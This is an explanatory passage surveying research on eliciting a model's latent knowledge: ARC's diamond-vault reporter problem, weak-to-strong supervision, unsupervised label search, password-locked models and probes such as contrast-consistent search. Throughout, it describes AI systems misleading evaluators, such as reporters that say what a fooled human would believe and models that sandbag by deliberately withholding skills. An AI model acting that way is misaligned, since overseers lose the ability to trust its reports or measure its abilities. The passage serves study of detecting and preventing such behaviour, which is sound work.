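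Some actions protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it but keep the camera showing it, and both get equally good ratings. The predictor could hardly have foreseen what the camera would show without inferring that someone would tamper with it, so its calculations contain information that the video doesn't show. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than the system could learn to fool them.

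To ask the system whether the diamond was really there, developers would attach a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. They would train the reporter on scenes that people fully understand, such as clumsy tampering attempts by a weaker AI system, and hope that it also answered honestly about plans that nobody could follow.

At least two very different reporters could do well in this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents as true. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and converts them into an answer such as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe. Both report a theft that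 leaves visible evidence. If a theft leaves none, the direct translator still reports it, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

### Three wrong labels in a hundred

A single mistake in the training labels is enough to favour the human simulator. Suppose a rater labels 100 videos by whether the diamond is still in the vault. In three of them, the thief has taped a photograph of the diamond over the lens, which fools the rater each time. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) uses this trick to explain the problem.

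| Training videos | Truth | Rater's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with no theft | present | present | present | present |
| 37 with a visible theft | gone | gone | gone | gone |
| 3 with a photograph over the lens | gone | present | gone | present |
| **Labels matched** | | | **97** | **100** |

Training for agreement with the labels discourages the reporter from answering correctly on the three questions the rater got wrong. If those three errors had been random, they would have reduced both reporters' agreement with the labels equally.

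The direct translator might still win if training also favours simplicity and it is the simpler reporter. One way to compare the two reporters is to add the length of each one's description to the length of a list of the labels it doesn't match. If the direct translator doesn't match three labels out of 100, there are 161,700 possible sets of exceptions, so its list takes about 17 bits. It then wins if its description is more than about 17 bits shorter than the human simulator's. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, a list of 3,000 exceptions takes about 19,400 bits. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore favours the human simulator. Real training doesn't add up bits in this way, but any fixed preference for simplicity will face a similar problem as the errors accumulate.

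Christiano and colleagues were fairly optimistic about reducing such errors. Developers could count an answer as wrong only when a person was confident that another was better. They could train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, or recheck the few labels that most affected the reporter's behaviour. In the example, a critic that mentioned the lens might lead the person to change the three wrong labels to "unsure". Both reporters would then match all 97 remaining labels, so the labels could not distinguish them. Most of ARC's work concerned this problem, which remains even when every label is correct.

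### Helping the evaluator

ARC tested ideas by having one researcher propose a training method and another describe a possible model on which it would fail. One proposal was to have someone operate the vault, try to fool the other raters and then supply the labels. If the person who taped up the photographs labels the videos, the scores in the table reverse, with the direct translator matching 100 labels and a reporter that simulates the fooled rater matching 97.

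The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful person. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a human operator might think of. A rater may overlook the one the operator used, but a reporter that simulates a rater who checks all 100 will match every label. This reporter fails later, when the system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

Developers might then use AI assistants to teach people what the system has learned. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these assistants were honest, but objected that training them could take too much computing power. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. People would still lack some of the system's knowledge unless developers devoted much more computing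 power to the assistants than to the system itself. ARC wanted a method efficient enough to compete with unsafe ones.

A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the changes to people's understanding of the world that would best help them predict the video. But the most accurate understanding might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. A person who adopted it could predict every pixel and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there. ARC calls the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones "ontology identification", and considered it a central part of the problem.

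### Penalising complexity or computation

Other proposals keep the same labels but add a training penalty meant to be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator. Penalizing complexity seems promising because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about everything they see, while the direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones.

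That dictionary could be very long, though. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the dictionary is short. If it represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, the dictionary has to specify which arrangements of them count as a person. The human simulator stays the same size however the predictor works, so it is simpler than the translator when the predictor is complicated enough. Christiano and colleagues admitted that their example of ever-deeper layers of physics was not very realistic, but thought that other mismatches could have the same effect.

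A penalty on computing time is meant to favor the direct translator, which can look up where the diamond is because the predictor has already computed it. The human simulator has to infer from the video what a person would conclude. The counterexample again involves an enormous predictor. If the training questions need only modest human reasoning, simulating that reasoning takes a fixed amount of computation, and searching through the predictor's calculations may take more. Harder questions might restore the direct translator's advantage, but only if it could answer them quickly. A question about an encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both reporters. ARC considered this counterexample much less conclusive than the earlier ones, because a well-chosen set of questions might overcome it.

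One variant penalises a reporter for relying on calculations that the predictor makes late. The predictor may calculate early on that a thief takes the diamond, and only later that a fake screen in front of the camera will tear and reveal the theft. The direct translator can answer at the early stage, but a human simulator has to wait for the whole video. The penalty can fail if the thief disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. The predictor then calculates that people will believe the diamond is safe before it calculates whether the theft will happen, so a reporter penalised for using late calculations could answer "safe" straight away.

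### Checking answers against each other

A human simulator may also give answers that look reasonable one at a time but odd together. Suppose a harmless-looking command helps to corrupt the camera. When the command appears, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the thief, so the camera will show a diamond about half the time. People don't know that the command matters and think the two events are equally unlikely.

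Whenever the camera shows a diamond, the human simulator therefore gives the two explanations equal probability. Across many videos, it reports tampering in about 25% and a successful defence in about 25%, but both together in well under 1%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of videos. The direct translator reports rates of 49% and 1%, with no such gap between the actual and expected overlap. Developers could penalise reporters whose answers show this gap.

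But a dishonest reporter could learn to pass the test by finding the correlations that would look suspicious and adjusting its answers to remove them. This takes extra computation, but possibly less than an honest reporter needs to translate from a very large predictor. Christiano and colleagues said this argument was far from conclusive and thought that some consistency check might still give honest reporting a large advantage.

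Another check is to rearrange the predictor's internal calculations and see whether the reporter still works. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this to testing a supposed translator of Chinese with a recording in Japanese. An honest translator will be lost, but a fraud who makes up plausible sentences will carry on. Similarly, a direct translator should stop working when the predictor changes, while a human simulator should keep working because it needs only the video and the actions. The counterexample is a reporter that recognises the original predictor and gives nonsense answers when attached to any other. If the predictor has a short description, recognising it adds little complexity to the reporter.

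### The case against planning for the worst case

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Christiano and colleagues rejected any method that failed in a situation they could coherently describe. They feared that a method that worked on human-level systems might stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Working on paper also let them examine many ideas in the time it would take to test one. This is a good way to find out what might go wrong, but a developer choosing between two imperfect methods also needs to know which failures real training tends to produce.

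Training may usually produce honest reporting. ARC's paper calls this plausible at first sight, since the predictor has to understand the scene anyway and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* makes a related argument about imperfect labels. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, so if a model already has a clear concept of the intended behaviour, that behaviour may be the simplest approximate fit to slightly wrong feedback. In the table, a reporter that learned "say whether the diamond is there" would be right 97% of the time and might never learn the exceptions.

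According to the same paper, this is likely to work less well for systematic errors, which a model can reproduce with an equally simple rule. The photograph example has errors of this kind, because the rule "say what the camera shows" fits all 100 labels. The experiments in which training for approval made people accept more wrong answers are also a reason not to rely on simplicity alone, though they didn't establish that the models knew the right answers.

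Some people expect to avoid the hardest cases by using weaker AI systems, whose work people can still check, to help solve the problem for stronger ones. ARC also wrote that if it had to act without a full solution, it would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator outputs what a person would have believed, so a lone alarming answer probably comes from a reporter that uses information the person lacked. This approach needs only one honest reporter among many, which is a much weaker requirement than having a method that always works.

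Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. ARC then held a contest, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes totaling $274,000, according to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*. By April 2022, his co-author Mark Xu still thought a full solution was plausible, with perhaps a one-in-three chance, and that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the opposite objection, quoted in the same article, which implies that ARC's worst case was not bad enough. He expected a system's abilities to increase suddenly and its concepts to change with them, so a reporter trained on the old concepts would stop working just when people most needed it. The objection's weight depends on whether abilities do increase suddenly, which arguments about reporters can't settle.

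### Theory and experiments from 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical counterpart to Christiano's argument about BAD in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a set of variables that influence one another, some of which the evaluator can't observe. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model that assigns a 70% probability to rain is honest if it answers "rain", even if the day turns out dry.

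One of their theorems shows that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, like the rater fooled by photographs, every "robustly capable" model trained on the feedback is dishonest and gives the evaluator's best guess. This follows almost directly from the definition of BAD. A model is robustly capable only if it gets the highest possible score in every situation, including new ones. Where the evaluator is predictably wrong, only the wrong answer gets that score. A direct translator that matches 97 of 100 labels isn't robustly capable, and real training may well stop short of a perfect score, so the theorem doesn't imply that three bad labels will turn a real model into a human simulator.

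The other main theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly labels 10,000 programs as working or faulty. A model that predicts whether a program works and one that predicts what the engineer would say both get a perfect score. They disagree only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't favor one model over another when both perform equally well may produce the model that predicts the engineer's answers.

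This rules out a guarantee based on the model's answers alone, but it gives no probability of failure. It also doesn't rule out methods that aren't indifferent, and ARC intended its penalties on complexity and computation to be such methods. The theory is less pessimistic than ARC's worst case in one respect, because it assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. It therefore doesn't cover a predictor that represents only atoms or fields. The paper offers no solutions.

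*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also reports a small experiment on a possible remedy, which is to describe the evaluator's weakness in each training prompt and then describe a better evaluator when people use the model. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model one-digit addition problems with a proposed answer, and trained it to say whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. If those values were evenly spread, agreeing and rejecting earned the same on average, so training without the descriptions would not favor rejecting wrong sums.

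| | Agreed with wrong sums | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The test prompt for the last row described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, stricter than any in training. Six of the nine training runs learned to follow the description and three remained as agreeable as before, a split that the averages don't show. The task was also fairly favourable, because some of the training evaluators were already strict enough to reward honesty.

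In the paper's other experiment, every training example was politically slanted and labelled with its slant. When asked for an unbiased response, the trained model scored 64.8% on even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the damage from the biased examples.

It is harder to say whether this would help with the diamond. Developers could label their training data "the evaluator sees only the camera" and later ask for answers that would satisfy an evaluator who sees everything. A direct translator would report the theft. A human simulator could instead predict what people imagine such an evaluator would say. If people can't detect the theft, they would imagine it saying that the diamond is safe. Developers can't use the addition problems to tell the two apart, because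 people already know the answers to one-digit sums.

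## Training a model with supervisors who know less than it does

Researchers can study how to supervise a model that knows more than its trainers by using questions that experts can answer but the trainers can't. Cotra proposed this in 2021 as part of her argument for practising on existing models. She called it sandwiching because the model knows more than its trainers but less than the experts.

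Translation is one of her examples. First, people fluent in English and French train a model to translate, to establish how well it can do. Then people who know only English, perhaps with a dictionary, try to train the same starting model to the same standard. They can use other models to explain difficult passages, or split the work among many people. If both trained models translate badly, the starting model probably lacks the skill, but if only the second does, the English-only supervisors failed to bring the skill out.

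The earliest experiments only partly tested whether people could train a model that knew more than they did. In 2020 OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts using people's comparisons of summaries, and its summaries were better than those the posters had written. But the raters could tell a good summary from a bad one, so the model hadn't gone much beyond what they could judge. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky cautioned that techniques developed this way might fail once a model learned to manipulate its supervisors.

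### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Experiments with people are slow, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the less expert people with a small language model. This model was the weak supervisor, meaning a person or model that knows less than the stronger model it trains. The researchers first trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger base model, the student, on those labels, including any mistakes. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels and treated its accuracy as the ceiling.

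Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student does better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured it by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 60% of the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor scores zero. The score is less reliable when the gap is small, because a chance difference of one point would count as half of a two-point gap.

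The researchers tested base models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks (such as judging the sentiment of a text), chess puzzles, and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The largest model took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| | Recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | Best improvement found |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, from about 25%, with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
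| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher recovery from training through two models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | A further 10–20 points from extra next-token training |

On the language tasks, the improvement came from an extra term in the training loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. This term slightly reduced the accuracy of smaller students, and none of the three improvements worked on every kind of task.

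The weak result on reward modelling matters because this task is the closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for models far more capable than people unless researchers found better methods. They didn't know why this task was harder. Perhaps a base model represents whether a review is positive more clearly than which answer ChatGPT's raters would like. The extra next-token training is consistent with that idea, since it helped even though the student was trained on the answers without labels showing which ones people preferred.

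### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student can get a high score and still copy many of its supervisor's errors. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions and the supervisor gets 60 right. The student agrees with it on 54 of those and corrects it on 18 of the other 40, so the student gets 72 right. The two models agree on 76 questions, 54 that both get right and 22 that both get wrong. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its supervisor on only 60.

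In many of the experiments, students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their supervisors clearly more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some errors. The students may have copied these errors, or both models may have found the same questions hard. Better evidence of copying is that when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. This is overoptimisation, with the supervisor's labels as the proxy. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points to the share recovered on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

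Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggested that large models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, and warned that this could make their results too optimistic. A model trained on human writing is likely to be much better at predicting human errors, so training it on a person's labels may more easily produce a human simulator, which answers as its evaluator would.

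They also warned that GPT-4's training text very probably included science questions like those in the tests, together with people's answers. Knowledge that nobody has written down may be harder to draw out. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer models that had learned from images without labels. The newer models still did much better than AlexNet.

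### Whether the labels taught the student anything

A student that outperforms its supervisor didn't necessarily have the knowledge beforehand. Suppose 101 similar examples have the same correct answer, and the supervisor has an independent 60% chance of labeling each one correctly. The most common label will be correct 98% of the time, and a student with no prior knowledge could learn the answer from it. Real supervisors' errors are less random, but averaging them out could explain some of the student's improvement over its supervisor.

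A prompting test gives better evidence. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and did no fine-tuning. On many of these tasks, this worked about as well for the largest models as fine-tuning on correct labels. Five examples can hardly teach a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so the largest models must already have had most of the skill. Smaller models did poorly with the same prompts, so fine-tuning may have taught them more.

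In practice, supervisors may know the answers to easy questions but not hard ones. Developers could then train a model on easy questions and hope that it does well on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tested this on six benchmarks, with questions divided into ten levels of difficulty. Training on easy questions helped less as the test questions got harder, across several families and sizes of model. Training on hard questions also transferred poorly to much easier ones. If supervisors can check only school arithmetic, training on it may therefore not bring out what the model knows about university mathematics.

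### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no supervisor. The method has a base model label examples, searches for a set of labels that fit together, and fine-tunes the model on those labels.

Fitting together has two parts. The first is how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For a set of examples x₁, x₂ and so on, with labels y₁, y₂ and so on, the researchers add up the logarithms of these predictions:

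P = Σ log(probability of yᵢ, given xᵢ and every other labelled example).

The second part is a count, I, of labels that contradict each other, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The total score is

U = αP − I,

where α is usually between 20 and 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The probabilities below are invented, and the calculation uses α = 50 and natural logarithms. Each contradictory pair counts twice, as in their formula.

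| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label, given the others | αP | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 90% | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| 1 and 3 | 70% | −71 | 0 | −71 |
| 1 and 4 | 20% | −322 | 0 | −322 |
| All four | 99% | −2 | 4 | −6 |

Labelling claims 2 and 4 true fits the model's idea of harmlessness, so each label makes the other more likely. Labelling claims 1 and 4 true fits no single idea, so the score drops sharply. But labelling everything true scores highest, because "true" is easy to predict when every other label is "true" and the penalty for contradictions is small. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score, U, left many contradictions, so their search also fixes them directly.

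Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent alternatives for the pair and choose whichever gives the highest U.
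4. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, keep it anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks.

With d = 5, the search keeps the worse labels 61% of the time at the first step but only 2% at the thousandth. Keeping worse labels early on lets it recover from a bad start. In one test, the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately.

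### Comparison with human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. Three of the tasks were to check solutions to school arithmetic problems, to judge answers to TruthfulQA questions, and to choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers from the Alpaca dataset. The fourth was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The researchers chose this task because models are much better at it than people, not because they wanted models to do it.

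| Accuracy after training on | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they are one person's choices and the test uses the majority view of four people. The gender task is close to a sandwiching experiment, but the blog's records take the place of the experts. Five annotators were right only about 60% of the time on this task, and the model did not show its full ability when given their labels as examples.

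The team also trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of answers that the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet had labelled, and used it to train a chatbot. On average, the chatbot matched one trained with Anthropic's high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models produced these scores, so they don't measure users' satisfaction. The reward model trained on Sonnet's labels was also less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account by the same team (Wen, Ankner and colleagues), reports that a chatbot built on the smaller Haiku 3.5 beat its human-supervised counterpart.

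The method can't draw out a preference that the model has no reason to consider. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. Someone who prefers poems about the sun would have to tell the model so, just as developers would still have to state the principles they want a chatbot to follow.

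### What the label search contributes

The fine-tuning labels came from the model itself, so they couldn't teach it outside facts, with one exception. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels, because it forced all the true answers to a question to share one label and all the false answers to share the other. If the model recognised one false answer, it could label the rest correctly without knowing anything about them.

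Shrivastava and colleagues then tried much simpler methods on the same tasks. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the accuracy gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. This is clear evidence of elicitation, because random labels contain no information about which answers are right. They can only show the model the kind of question and the form of the answer. Repeatedly feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap. The elaborate search may therefore be unnecessary on these tasks.

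They also had trouble reproducing the original method with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A user without correct labels wouldn't have known when to stop. The original prompts also ended in a stray space. Removing it improved accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples and more when it contained randomly labelled ones, so the published scores for the original method may be somewhat too low.

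The size of the training set also mattered. With about 2,000 examples, fine-tuning on self-made labels worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points, while the simple methods mostly failed to improve or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues thought the larger runs probably taught the model something new. If so, the ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment, which is set by training on correct labels, may partly reflect new learning, and a student that falls short of it isn't necessarily failing to use what it knows.

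### Coherent answers that are wrong

According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods of this kind look for the set of answers that is jointly most likely under the pretrained model. This is also the set with the shortest description in a code based on the model's own probabilities. There is therefore reason to expect better answers when the model has learned an accurate picture of the world. But popular errors can also be consistent with each other, so a set of labels that follows popular beliefs about first aid, including the coughing remedy, might be as easy to predict as one that follows what cardiologists know.

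*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of failure in several methods that use no labels, including repeated prompting with the model's own predictions, and in some that use labels only for much easier questions. In one experiment, each arithmetic problem had one right and one wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the solution's tense by less than 2. The researchers think agreement is more noticeable to the model than punctuation or tense, so the methods tend to find it instead of correctness.

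Similarly, when the prompt asked whether public statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods also labeled political opinions, which had no correct label, with nearly as much confidence as solutions to arithmetic problems.

Another test used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. In practice, most available examples would be harmless. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method that learned from them had more than a 75% chance of ranking a harmless sequence above a malicious one. A classifier trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger had an 87% chance of doing so with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

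Combining methods helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so their results don't directly apply to the experiments by Burns and colleagues. But the results suggest that a method's success on standard benchmarks is a poor guide to how well it works on questions nobody can check, where a developer might not notice that it had found the wrong concept.

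### Models trained to withhold a skill

In most of these experiments, researchers had to infer that the model already had the skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made sure of it by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password.

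They say a model exhibits a skill if it performs well on typical requests, and possesses the skill if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A prompt asking for a professional translation is reasonable, but one containing a whole French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the skill. A password-locked model therefore possesses its skill without exhibiting it, and its score with the password shows how much skill there is to recover.

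For tasks that required a long answer, such as writing programs, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out a skill the model already had. Demonstrations from one subject also often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

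On mathematics, demonstrations at one level of difficulty restored performance at the others. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reports much worse results for ordinary models. One likely reason is that the locked model had already learned to solve the hard problems and only needed to stop imitating the weak model, while an ordinary model may still have to learn to solve them.

Training on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, worked less well. It raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password, which resembles the weak-to-strong results. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could tell which answers were correct, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the skill. It failed on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model almost never produced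 a correct solution to reinforce.

These models may be easier to unlock than models that hide a skill for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the skill deliberately, which may make it easier to recover, and they hid it using a simple rule, a password. In a small-scale test, models that learned to hide a skill from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later.

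A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability in an evaluation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary failure and from safety refusals, because the model suppresses the skill strategically and only in some contexts. The paper reports that switching off certain attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, brought out more of the hidden ability while barely affecting honest performance.

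Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, also changed a model's internal state, setting one component to a level typical of honest answers. In eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94–101% of the gap between withheld and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning. They found the component using school science questions, but adjusting it also recovered withheld knowledge in a different, hazardous field. The models must already have had that knowledge, because the school questions contained none of it.

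However, the component differed depending on whether the researchers had used prompt instructions, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make the model withhold its skill. An evaluator who doesn't know why a model is underperforming would therefore have trouble knowing which component to adjust.

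## Reading knowledge from a model's internal activations

Evaluators who adjust a component of a model to bring out an answer still rely on the model's output. They can instead ignore the output and look in the activations for what the model represents as true. Even if training has rewarded a model for repeating the coughing myth, its activations might represent the claim as false.

Gekhman and colleagues reported a 40% hidden-knowledge gap using probes trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Such labels are possible for a factual question, such as which company made a bus, but not for a plan that nobody can understand. Predictable mistakes in the labels would also favour a probe that acts as a human simulator, predicting what a person would believe rather than what is true.

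### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Write out a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
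2. Run both versions through the model and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This is meant to remove the difference between the two words, leaving the difference between true and false.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is true.

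The loss for each pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every statement, so the second term penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
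| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

To answer the question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the top row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

The bottom two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers. CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so even a useless probe would score at least 50%. They also described a way to identify the true group that could, in principle, work without labels.

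The tests covered six models and ten sets of questions, including film reviews and common-sense problems. The average accuracies below leave out one model that had been trained on most of the question sets.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, corrected for a bias towards one answer | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 83.7% |

CCS did slightly better than the models' outputs, but the labelled probe shows that it missed much of the information in the activations.

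To check whether CCS still worked when a model's output was wrong, Burns and colleagues put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have known better than it answered, but the unusual prompt may simply have confused it, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect on its output. The prompt hardly affected most of the other models. The researchers did not test models that were lying, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

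### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that CCS's loss is not specific to knowledge. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, by setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero. A probe that answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of words and "No" to the rest therefore has the same loss as one that always answers correctly.

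The proof doesn't establish that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. The researchers therefore tested whether irrelevant text would disrupt the method. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and ran them through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%. In many training runs, CCS had learned to tell the two words apart perfectly.

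In a more realistic test, the prompt mentioned whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. CCS and two simpler methods mostly predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may only have detected whether the proposed answer matched the word attributed to her. In another test, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. For companies on which she had stated no opinion, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answers she would have given.

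These results suggest that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent. That feature may sometimes be truth, since CCS was accurate on the original prompts. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS relies on the implicit assumption that the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" is knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a good set of consistency checks would leave only a few features, from which researchers could pick out the model's own knowledge. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs may be consistent. Researchers knew what the reviews said, so they noticed that CCS had found Alice's opinion, but they would have no such check on questions that nobody can answer.

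### What would make an internal state a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained on labels could also fail on something as basic as negation. After training on other subjects, their probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b judged 82.6% of scientific statements correctly. On negated scientific statements, such as that the Earth doesn't orbit the Sun, accuracy was 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised that accuracy only to 52.6%.

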